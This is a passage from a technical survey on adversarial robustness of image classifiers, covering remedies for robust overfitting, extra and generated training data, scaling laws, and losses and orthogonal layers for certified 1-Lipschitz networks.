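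Weight averaging does not prevent robust overfitting, because the earlier, better weights gradually lose their influence on the average. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, therefore expected averaging to help more if another method kept robust accuracy from falling. They found that MixUp prevented the fall without averaging, but its best robust accuracy was below that of ordinary random crops. When they added averaging to MixUp, robust accuracy rose throughout training and overtook the best result with crops.

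CutMix, which replaces part of one picture with part of another, worked best. It reached 60.07% on CIFAR-10, 2.93 points above the previous record without extra data. Without weight averaging, Cutout peaked at about the same level as CutMix but still overfitted, and averaging helped it less. Earlier researchers had tried such augmentations without success, and *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) attributes the improvement to combining them with weight averaging.

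### Unlabelled images

Augmented pictures stay close to the originals, so they supply little of the additional data needed for robustness, according to the theory of Schmidt and colleagues. New photographs supply more, and unlabelled ones are easy to collect. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed a way to use them, called robust self-training, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). An ordinary classifier trained on the labelled pictures first guesses labels for the new ones, called pseudo-labels. A second network then trains on both sets with the TRADES loss.

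Rice and colleagues reached the 59.8% in the table above, 6.5 points more than early stopping alone, by using 500,000 pseudo-labelled images of this kind from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. In the experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, adding 500,000 images from the same dataset eliminated robust overfitting.

Unlabelled images seem to improve robustness almost as much as labelled ones. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues (2019) started with 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and added unlabelled ones. Robust accuracy rose by 21.7 points, over 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images. They also proved that, in a simple statistical model, learning without labels needs the same amount of data as learning with them, up to a constant factor.

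Pseudo-labels work because clean accuracy is easier to learn than robust accuracy. In the hypercube example of Prach and Lampert, the ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature to label any new corner correctly. A robust learner can then memorise that corner, so unlabelled inputs are as useful there as labelled ones.

### Generated images

The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset is no longer available because it contained offensive images. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) asked whether generated images could replace it, even if the generator was trained only on the classifier's original training set.

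Their first generator was crude. For each CIFAR-10 class, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian to the 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples without filtering them. The samples were extremely blurry, but robust accuracy rose by 0.93 percentage points when each training batch was 20% samples and 80% real images. Any share of real images between 50% and 90% improved robust accuracy, and smaller shares reduced it.

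Better pictures come from a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. The full method trains a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier on the original pictures, generates a large set of new ones and has the classifier label them. The robust network then minimises

α × adversarial loss on real pictures + (1 − α) × adversarial loss on generated pictures,

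where α sets the balance. With this method, Gowal and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 66.10% on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.14% for the best earlier network without extra data. This was also slightly above the 65.87% that the earlier network reached with additional real photographs.

Gowal and colleagues give conditions under which generated data are as good as real data. The labelling classifier must label all realistic pictures correctly. If the robust network has limited size, the generator must also reproduce the true distribution of pictures. If the network has unlimited size, the generator only has to produce every kind of realistic picture with some probability, as long as it never produces adversarial examples for the labelling classifier. This helps explain why even blurry samples can be useful, though no real generator or classifier meets the conditions exactly.

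On the hypercube, a generator trained on 50,000 examples has no information about the labels of the other corners, so it would give the tiny feature the wrong sign about half the time, and the classifier would then assign the wrong labels. Unlabelled real data would solve that problem. The large gains on CIFAR-10 suggest that photographs, unlike the hypercube with its arbitrary rule, have regularities that a generator can learn from the training set.

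With newer generators, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, 4.58 and 8.03 points above the previous records. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations also consistently improved adversarial training.

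### A scaling law for robust accuracy

How far can larger networks and more generated pictures go? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained wide residual networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 pictures. They measured the quality of the pictures by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is zero when they match. For N parameters and D training pictures, they fitted

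loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16.

The loss here is the TRADES loss on test images, and robust accuracy is roughly 1.26 − 0.75 × loss. With 316 million parameters and 100 million images from the best generator (FID 1.65), the three terms of the loss are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56. Their sum is 0.73, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 71%.

Adding parameters and images shrinks only the first two terms. With unlimited amounts of both, the third term would still limit robust accuracy to about 84% with this generator and about 90% with a perfect one. Even if N and D grow together at the best rate, ten times as much computation reduces the first two terms by only about a quarter.

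The scaling law implied that Wang and colleagues' network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its number of training images. Using the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% robust accuracy, almost a point higher than Wang and colleagues' network. Their best network had 366 million parameters, was trained on 500 million samples, and reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

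An ordinary training update takes about as much computation as three forward passes through the network. An adversarial training update takes about 27, of which 21 go into the ten-step attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. This is several hundred million times the computation used to train their best network. The estimate also assumes an unlimited supply of perfect images. Such a large extrapolation is very uncertain, but it is a strong reason to favour better methods over larger training runs.

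The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's 2026 comparison was 75.28%, only 1.6 points above this result. Gains this small need careful checking. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a version of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network with an extra operation added after training. This version scored 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under an attack adapted to that operation. The original network scored 42.66%, so it ranks higher.

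### Perturbed images that people misread

To check whether the predicted ceiling of 90% was an error in the fitted law, Bartoldson and colleagues showed three members of their team the 2,629 perturbed test pictures that their best network had misclassified. The three averaged only about 64% accuracy, 25 percentage points lower than on the unperturbed versions. Assuming they would have recognised all of the other 7,371 pictures, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

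The team also showed the perturbed pictures to GPT-4. They counted a picture as valid only if at least two of the four judges, or one person with high confidence, gave it the original label. By this test, 727 pictures were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For instance, one perturbed picture of a horse looked like a dog.

Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction can only raise the score, because nobody checked the pictures the network had classified correctly. The study was also small, and its participants knew the dataset well. Still, the result suggests that invalid pictures account for a substantial part of the remaining error on this benchmark.

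The result also limits what we can conclude from the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. Each test picture is at least 0.220 from every training picture of another class, so a perturbation of at most 0.031 leaves it at least 0.189 from all of them. People may still see one of the other classes in the perturbed picture. Large distances between the pictures in a dataset therefore do not guarantee that every small perturbation preserves what a picture shows.

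### Local smoothness and the robust gap

These studies focus on accuracy and mostly leave open whether the more accurate networks are also smoother with respect to their input. Wu, Xia and Wang measured how the loss responds to changes in the weights, not the input. In a linear layer, changing the weights W by V changes the output by Vx, while changing the input x by δ changes it by Wδ, and either of these output changes can be small when the other is large.

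Yang and colleagues measured both the local Lipschitz constant and the robust gap, and found in their TRADES and dropout results that the two did not always change together. They report only one value of each per network, so we can't tell how the constant changes as robust overfitting develops.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 13 training methods with 229 networks on seven datasets, measuring robustness to both attacks and random perturbations. Adversarial training and its variants, including TRADES, improved both kinds of robustness but lowered clean accuracy and increased generalisation error. Methods that train on random perturbations had higher clean accuracy and generalised better, but they were less robust to attacks.

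Zhang, Wang and colleagues also give an upper bound on the generalisation error of adversarial training. For a large training set and T weight updates, it is approximately

T × 2G × (4Hε + 2G)/(2J + G²).

G is the maximum rate at which the scores change with the weights. H and J limit how quickly that rate changes with the input and with the weights. The bound grows with the attack radius ε and with T, which is consistent with the benefit of early stopping. It stays positive when ε is zero, so part of it does not depend on attacks. The bound does not include the Lipschitz constant of the scores with respect to the input.

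## The choice of loss in 1-Lipschitz networks

The remedies for robust overfitting raise accuracy under attack but do not certify any predictions. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies every prediction within a radius equal to the margin between its two highest scores, divided by √2. It cannot widen this margin by scaling up its scores, so the loss function largely determines how much clean accuracy training gives up for larger margins. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues argue in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that these networks' reputation for poor accuracy comes partly from an unsuitable loss, not from the limit on the Lipschitz constant.

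### Any decision boundary

A limit on the Lipschitz constant does not restrict the shape of the decision boundary. Take any boundary between two classes, and let f(x) be the distance from x to the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. If x and x′ lie on the same side, the triangle inequality shows that their distances to the boundary differ by at most ‖x − x′‖. If they lie on opposite sides, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point z, so

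|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖ = ‖x − x′‖.

This signed distance function therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1, however jagged the boundary. Its certificates are also exact, because the nearest point on the boundary lies at distance |f(x)|. Unlike the distance construction of Yang and colleagues, it does not need separated classes, but its certified radius is tiny for inputs close to the boundary.

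Trained networks can come close to this ideal. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to learn the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve. They also assigned random labels to the CIFAR-100 training images. A network with two orthogonal layers of 1,024 units and a final layer learned 99.9% of these labels. Its accuracy on new images was 1%, the same as guessing among 100 classes.

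### Temperature

The cross-entropy loss has a setting, the temperature t, that most software fixes at 1. Let M be the margin of the correct class, which is negative for a misclassified picture. With two classes, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−M/t)).

(Béthune and colleagues write τ for 1/t and call τ the temperature.) The table compares two temperatures. The slope is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin grows, so it measures how strongly training acts to increase a picture's margin.

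| Temperature | Loss at M = 0.5 | Slope at M = 0.5 | Slope at M = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 1/8 | 0.018 | 0.14 | 7.86 |

At temperature 1, the loss gradient for a misclassified image with a margin of −0.5 is only 1.6 times as large as for a correctly classified image with a margin of 0.5, so training keeps moving the correctly classified image further from the boundary. At temperature 1/8, the ratio is 55, so training concentrates on correcting the misclassified image.

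Training can enlarge an ordinary network's weights, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Béthune and colleagues prove that the network's Lipschitz constant must grow without limit as its cross-entropy on the training set approaches zero. In their MNIST experiment, the largest spectral norm of any layer grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

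A 1-Lipschitz network cannot keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by scaling up its scores. The difference between two of its scores changes by at most √2 times the change in the input, so if two pictures of different classes lie a distance D apart, their margins add up to at most √2 × D. With D = 1, the margins average at most 0.71, and at temperature 1 the average loss is at least 0.40 even if the network classifies both pictures correctly. Small margins barely reduce the loss: a network that gets every picture right with a margin of 0.01 has a loss of 0.688, compared with 0.693 for a network that gives both classes the same score.

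At a high temperature, weights that misclassify more pictures can have a lower loss. Suppose one choice of weights gives two pictures margins of 0.5 each, and another gives them margins of 2 and −0.5, misclassifying the second picture. At temperature 4, the average loss is 0.633 for the first choice and 0.616 for the second, so minimising the loss favours the second. At temperature 1/8, the losses are 0.018 and 2.01, so it favours the first.

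When t is very large, the loss is approximately log 2 − M/(2t), so minimising it amounts to maximising the average margin. Béthune and colleagues prove that a function with the largest possible average margin can misclassify almost half of all inputs, even when the two classes do not overlap.

Whether a temperature is high depends on the scale of the inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, all distances are 255 times as large, and the margins can be too. A temperature of 1 then has the same effect as a temperature of 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale.

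### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

Béthune and colleagues trained one convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 at six temperatures, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and no data augmentation. The table gives percentages of held-out images. The certified radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are standard in this field.

| Temperature | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
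|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 1/4 | 62.1 | 42.9 | 25.5 | 13.1 |
| 1/2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 33.0 | 23.1 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 29.3 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| 4 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 33.5 | 29.7 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 1/8 raises clean accuracy by almost 12 points but nearly eliminates certified accuracy at the largest radius. The best temperature is 1/2 for a radius of 0.14, 1 for 0.28 and 2 for 0.42, so choosing the loss well requires choosing a radius first.

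All the clean accuracies are low for CIFAR-10. A smaller network with 0.4 million parameters, trained with augmentation and a tuned loss, reached 88.2%, still less than ordinary networks achieve.

The certificates understate robustness most at low temperatures. At a radius of 0.14, the network trained at temperature 1/8 kept 52.5% accuracy under a projected-gradient attack, 22 points above its certified accuracy. At temperature 4, the gap was 2.5 points.

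The final temperature seems to matter more than the route to it. On Fashion-MNIST, Béthune and colleagues started one network at temperature 1 and another at 1/4, then moved both gradually to 1/2. Both ended with about 77% validation accuracy, and their predictions matched on 93.5% of the validation images. At a given temperature, wider networks had higher accuracy and larger margins. Béthune and colleagues therefore advise against comparing two architectures by a single training run each, since the two may be at different points on the same trade-off.

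### Generalisation guarantees

Béthune and colleagues also claim that 1-Lipschitz networks generalise better in theory. For any loss that is itself Lipschitz, they prove that the lowest training loss a 1-Lipschitz function can reach converges to the lowest expected loss on new inputs as the training set grows. Ordinary networks have no such guarantee, because their Lipschitz constant is unbounded. The theorem does not give a rate, and the covering-number bound described earlier suggests that convergence can be extremely slow when inputs have many dimensions.

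A second result concerns classifiers that abstain whenever |f(x)| is below a threshold m. If the inputs fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, the VC dimension of this family is at most (3/m)^d. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, and Béthune and colleagues conclude that a network can be any size without risk of overfitting, provided m is suitable. But with d = 20 and m = 0.1, the bound is about 3.5 × 10²⁹, and the earlier count of points that fit in such a ball shows that the true value is also enormous.

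The paper's random-label experiment contradicts its practical conclusion. With a loss that rewards margins, the network fitted 99.8% of the random CIFAR-100 labels and had a certified accuracy of 91% on the training images at radius 0.14. With cross-entropy at temperature 1/256, it fitted 99.9% of the labels, but its certified accuracy was only 38%. The choice of loss greatly changed the training margins, but neither network learned anything useful about new images.

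In experiments on subsets of CIFAR-10, the best temperature at a radius of 0.14 was 1 or 2 when the network had between 2% and 25% of the training images, and 1/2 when it had half or all of them. Encouraging larger margins evidently helps when there is little data, although some of the differences were under one point.

### Losses with a target margin

Cross-entropy never stops rewarding a larger margin. The hinge loss stops at a target m:

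max(0, m − M).

A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of √2 × ε to certify a radius ε, so √2 × ε is a natural choice for the target margin m. For ε = 36/255, m is about 0.20, so an image with a margin of 0.5 has zero loss. Below the target, the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is the same for every image, whether it is badly misclassified or almost certified.

The margin-rewarding loss in the random-label experiment adds a second term to the hinge:

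−M + α × max(0, m − M).

Serrurier and co-workers introduced the hinge-Kantorovich–Rubinstein loss, in which α weights the hinge term. With α = 0, minimising it only maximises the average margin, and as α grows it approaches the plain hinge loss.

In 2022, Prach and Lampert combined a target with an adjustable temperature. Their loss subtracts an offset m from the score of the correct class, divides all the scores by t, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. With two classes, this gives

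t × log(1 + e^((m − M)/t)).

The expression is a hinge loss with a rounded corner, and it becomes the exact hinge loss as t approaches zero. In their later experiments on training set size, Prach and Lampert usually set both m and t to 1/4. An image with a margin of 0.5 then has a loss of 0.078, and a misclassified image with a margin of −0.5 has a gradient 3.5 times as large. To fit the training set with large certificates, they raised the offset m to √2, the margin needed for a radius of 1. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy further.

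A related method, GloRo (2021), adds a class that stands for "not certified". This class's score is the second-highest score plus √2 × ε, so it is the highest exactly when the top class's lead is too small for the certificate. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all classes, including the added one.

The offset can also differ between wrong classes. Write F_y for the score of the correct class and F_j for the score of a wrong class j. Cross-entropy with a separate offset m_j for each wrong class is

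log(1 + sum over j ≠ y of e^(F_j + m_j − F_y)).

EMMA, which Kai Hu and co-workers introduced in 2023, adjusts these offsets for each picture during training. Brau and colleagues explain that it requires a large radius against the class that is close, rather than equally against all classes. For example, a picture of a cat may need a wide margin over "dog" but not over "truck".

### Limited capacity and logit annealing

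Singla and co-workers (2022) used a more aggressive method, certificate regularisation, which subtracts γ × max(M, 0) from the cross-entropy. This term rewards a larger margin M on every correctly classified image, even if the margin is already large, and is zero for misclassified images. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, object that the gradient is discontinuous at M = 0 and that the extra term can dominate the cross-entropy.

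They also argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity for large margins everywhere. Their argument uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for misclassified pictures and falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin rises from zero to a target c. With high probability,

average ramp loss in training ≥ error rate on new inputs − 2 × Rademacher complexity − a small term.

This is a standard generalisation bound, rearranged. If a family of functions has little capacity to fit arbitrary labels, its training loss cannot be far below its test error. For 1-Lipschitz networks, this capacity is at most the average input length divided by c. Lai and colleagues conclude that training cannot enlarge all the margins indefinitely and should use the network's limited capacity where it is most useful.

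The numbers do not support this for CIFAR-10. With inputs of length 14 and a target of 0.2, the limit on the complexity is 70. An error rate is at most 1, so the lower bound on the training loss is far below zero and does not constrain the loss. Prach and Lampert's networks, trained without augmentation, also reached margins of √2 on nearly all the training images.

Capacity may still matter in ordinary training, because augmentation greatly increases the variety of images a network has to fit. In Prach and Lampert's test on the first 16 principal components, for instance, augmentation lowered certified training accuracy from 97% to 64%.

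The logit annealing loss of Lai and colleagues is

−T × (1 − p)^β × log p.

Here p is the probability of the correct class after subtracting an offset ξ from that class's score and dividing all scores by the temperature T. Without the middle factor, this is Prach and Lampert's loss. The middle factor shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1, so images with large margins soon stop influencing training.

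For example, with two classes, T = ξ = 1/4 and β = 2, the loss without the factor is 0.328 at a margin of zero and 0.078 at a margin of 0.5, a ratio of about 4. With the factor, the losses are 0.175 and 0.006, a ratio of about 31.

On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation added and 0.284 with logit annealing. Certificate regularisation also increased the variance of the radii from 0.073 to 0.100, while logit annealing increased it to 0.080. This fits the idea that much of the effect of certificate regularisation is on images that already have large margins.

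Lai and colleagues trained several networks with and without logit annealing. LiResNet is an earlier network from the group that proposed EMMA, so its results presumably compare logit annealing with EMMA. Lai and colleagues designed BRONet themselves and trained a medium and a large version. The table shows the change in percentage points when they added logit annealing.

| Training data and network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
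|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, medium BRONet | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, large BRONet | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-100, large BRONet | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| ImageNet, LiResNet | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 and 4 million generated pictures, LiResNet | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| ImageNet and 2 million generated pictures, LiResNet | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

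For the medium BRONet on CIFAR-10, the new loss mostly traded accuracy at large radii for accuracy at small ones. Changing the temperature might have done the same. The ImageNet results are more convincing because accuracy rose at every radius. At the largest radius, the loss accounts for 1.8 of the 2.7 points that Lai and colleagues gained over LiResNet, and changes to the architecture account for the rest.

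### Activation functions

Many researchers have blamed the low accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks on the networks themselves. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) write that earlier Lipschitz models often underfit even CIFAR-100 and soon stopped improving as they grew. A 1-Lipschitz network can fit random labels on that dataset, so the Lipschitz limit alone cannot explain the underfitting. The loss and the activation function are both possible causes.

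The function |x|, which Huster and colleagues used to study ReLU networks, is a simple example. If each layer's spectral norm is limited to 1, the first layer can map x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). ReLU then replaces the negative number with zero, and the last layer adds the two numbers and divides by √2. The result is |x|/2, which has only half the desired slope.

GroupSort, an activation that Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed in 2019, sorts small groups of numbers instead. Sorting the same pair in descending order gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). A last layer that subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2 returns exactly |x|, and its spectral norm is also 1. The product of the norms now equals the true Lipschitz constant. The same idea works for ℓ∞ distance, where the first layer can output x and −x, and the last layer can keep the larger one.

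GroupSort only reorders the numbers in a vector, so it never shortens the vector, whereas ReLU can shorten it by setting negative numbers to zero. Anil and co-workers proved that a ReLU network that preserves the length of gradients at every layer can only compute a linear function plus a constant. They also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, if suitable norms limit their weights.

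This proof does not settle the question for image classifiers because it limits the absolute values of the weights in each row, while practical networks, including those of Béthune and colleagues, mostly use orthogonal matrices. Brau and colleagues add that nobody has proved a general result for networks with several outputs, which any classifier with more than two classes needs. Murari and co-workers proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output.

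Approximation theorems allow networks of any size, so a particular network may still be too small. Hu and colleagues report that their models, which use a different activation, kept improving up to billions of parameters. The plateau in earlier models therefore probably came from how researchers built and trained them rather than from a limit on what 1-Lipschitz functions can represent.

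## Scaling up certified 1-Lipschitz networks

According to Hu and colleagues, most certified networks have had at most about 32 million parameters. Many 1-Lipschitz layers weaken the signal, which reduces the margins, and layers that avoid this loss have required a lot of computation. LipNeXt reduces that computation enough to train networks with two billion parameters, and its results give some idea of when a larger network helps and when it needs more data.

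### Orthogonal layers and the product bound

Limiting every layer's spectral norm to 1 makes a network 1-Lipschitz, but its scores may then change far more slowly than the limit allows. In the earlier two-layer example, one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 0.5, and the other layer swaps these factors. Dividing each layer by its spectral norm of 3 reduces the factors to 1 and 1/6. The product bound is then 1, but the network's true constant is 1/6, so certificates based on the bound are six times smaller than the true constant would allow.

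An orthogonal matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. All its singular values are 1, and ‖Wx‖ = ‖x‖ for every x. Since W shrinks no direction, it does not matter which directions the next layer stretches. Sorting activations such as GroupSort only reorder their inputs, and near almost every input they apply a fixed permutation. A chain of square orthogonal layers and sorting activations therefore acts like an orthogonal matrix there, and its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, equal to the product bound.

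Orthogonal layers also help training, because the gradient passes backwards through the same matrices. *LipSSD* (2026), which applies 1-Lipschitz layers to object detection, keeps all the singular values close to 1 for this reason. If each of 20 layers shrank the gradient by a factor of 0.7, less than a thousandth of it would reach the first layer.

The certificate can still be loose, because a layer that turns 512 numbers into ten scores cannot preserve the length of every vector, and because the certificate assumes that a perturbation moves the scores in the most damaging direction. Lai and colleagues certified 69.9% of CIFAR-10 test images for a medium-sized BRONet at a radius of 36/255 (0.14), while the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 76.1%. At 108/255 (0.42), the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%.

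### Cayley, AOL and block reflector layers

Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal, so many methods train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the layer's weights from it. The Cayley transform first forms A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A. The weights are then

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Transposing W gives (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), so

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

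The two middle factors commute, so the product simplifies to I. For example, if A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), then W is a rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert only rescales the columns of θ. It divides column i by √Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the sum of the absolute dot products of column i with every column, including itself. To see why the norm cannot exceed 1, write Gᵢⱼ for the dot product of columns i and j, and let yᵢ = xᵢ/√Dᵢ. Then

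‖Wx‖² = sum of Gᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ ≤ sum of |Gᵢⱼ|(yᵢ² + yⱼ²)/2 = sum of Dᵢyᵢ² = ‖x‖².

If the columns are perpendicular, AOL divides each one by its length, and a square matrix becomes exactly orthogonal. The layer that stretches by 3 and 0.5 becomes the identity, whereas spectral normalisation would give factors of 1 and 1/6. If the columns aren't perpendicular, some directions still shrink. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) ends up with singular values of 1 and 1/3. Hu and colleagues note that AOL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

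BRONet uses the block reflector, which Lai and colleagues compute from a tall matrix V with m rows and n columns:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the column space of V, so P² = P. The matrix W = I − 2P is symmetric, and W² = I − 4P + 4P² = I, so W is orthogonal. It reverses vectors in the column space of V and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). It maps (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves (2, −1) unchanged.

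A single block reflector cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. The rotation in the Cayley example requires two reflections. V must also have fewer columns than rows, because any invertible square V gives −I.

Researchers use the Fourier transform to apply the Cayley transform or the block reflector to a convolution. It turns a circular convolution, which wraps around at the image edges, into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. If all these matrices preserve length, so does the convolution. This takes a lot of computation, because a 32 × 32 grid has 1,024 frequencies and symmetry only halves the number that must be computed. With 512 channels, inverting a 512 × 512 matrix at each remaining frequency takes on the order of 70 billion multiplications per layer for every update.

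A block reflector inverts only an n × n matrix. On CIFAR-100, reducing n from 3m/4 to m/8 cut the time per epoch from 3.75 to 1.57 minutes without lowering certified accuracy at radius 0.14. Other methods avoid the Fourier transform. In *Orthogonium*, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) build orthogonal filters directly and report that training on ImageNet takes at most 13% longer than with ordinary convolutions.

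### Penalties based on power iteration

GloRo and LiResNet leave the weights unrestricted and estimate each layer's norm by power iteration. GloRo assigns an image to a "not certified" class unless its margin, the gap between its two highest class scores, exceeds a threshold proportional to L, the product of the estimated norms. Larger weights therefore help only if the margins grow faster than L. LiResNet is a residual network whose training loss also includes the product of its blocks' estimated Lipschitz constants.

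BRONet uses both orthogonal matrices and a power-iteration penalty. Lai and colleagues found that it trained better when the penalty replaced the orthogonal matrix in the first layer, and on ImageNet they made the same change in six more layers.

They also compared seven kinds of convolutional layer in the LiResNet architecture, using generated data. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.14 was 78.3% with block reflectors, 78.1% with power-iteration penalties and 77.7% with Cayley layers, and the lowest of the seven was 76.4%. Memory limits forced them to use fewer Cayley layers, which put that method at a slight disadvantage. The choice of layer seems to affect computing requirements more than accuracy.

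### Training on the set of orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and changes them only by rotation. For a weight matrix X with loss gradient G, the basic update is

A = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2, followed by X ← X × exp(−ηA),

where η is the learning rate. A is skew-symmetric, and the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is always orthogonal, so the new X is orthogonal too. LipNeXt also adjusts the step sizes with a version of the Adam optimiser.

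In two dimensions, if −ηA has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), its exponential is a rotation by a radians. An ordinary gradient step would instead add this matrix to I, which would lengthen every vector by a factor of √(1 + a²). With a = 0.1 the factor is only 1.005, but a thousand such steps would multiply lengths by about 145.

Computing the exponential exactly at every update would be too slow. LipNeXt uses the first terms of its series,

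exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + A⁴/24 + …,

where A now stands for the whole exponent. It stops after the A² term if the root of the sum of A's squared entries is below 0.05, after A³ if it is below 0.25, and after A⁴ if it is below 1. For larger values it computes the full exponential. Large networks need small learning rates, so the short versions are usually accurate enough. For a rotation of 0.03 radians, stopping after A² lengthens vectors by only about one part in ten million.

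These errors accumulate, so LipNeXt corrects them after each pass through the training data by setting every singular value back to 1. This step takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once per pass.

The training also uses Lookahead, which regularly averages the current weights with those from several steps earlier. An average of orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, the average of the identity and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead starts from the earlier matrix and applies half of the rotation accumulated since then, or 45 degrees in this example. Without Lookahead, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.14 fell from 73.2% to 72.4%, and without the correction of the singular values it fell to 72.3%.

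During training, a Cayley or block reflector layer has to recompute its orthogonal matrix from its parameters θ and pass gradients through that calculation. LipNeXt avoids this because its weights are already orthogonal. Its updates need at most five extra matrix multiplications, unless a step is very large.

### Spatial shifts, absolute values and pooling

This update works for matrices but not for convolutional filters, for which Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It moves some channels one position up, down, left or right, and leaves the rest in place. By default, a sixteenth of the channels move in each direction.

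Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel circular convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Their proof has a gap, and the claim is false when the filter is as wide as the image. For example, on a ring of three positions, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves all distances.

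The claim does hold for filters much narrower than the image. A one-dimensional convolution preserves distances only if shifted copies of its filter are perpendicular to each other. If the filter has two or more non-zero entries, some shift lines up the first non-zero entry of one copy with the last non-zero entry of the other. The inner product of the two copies then has exactly one non-zero term, so they cannot be perpendicular.

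In each block, LipNeXt adds a learned number to every position so that the network can distinguish locations in the image. It multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts some of them, and multiplies by Rᵀ. It then applies another orthogonal matrix and the activation function. R allows the shifts to affect different mixtures of channels in different blocks. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 fell to 53.6% without any shifts and to 67.4% when every channel was shifted.

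LipNeXt's activation replaces three quarters of the channels with their absolute values and leaves the others unchanged. It is as expressive as sorting pairs of numbers. For example, the pair (1, 3) can be sorted by rotating it to (−2, 4)/√2, taking the absolute value of the first number, and rotating back to get (3, 1). LipNeXt can learn these rotations as part of its orthogonal matrices. With sorting as the activation, its certified accuracy was 72.7%, half a point lower than with absolute values.

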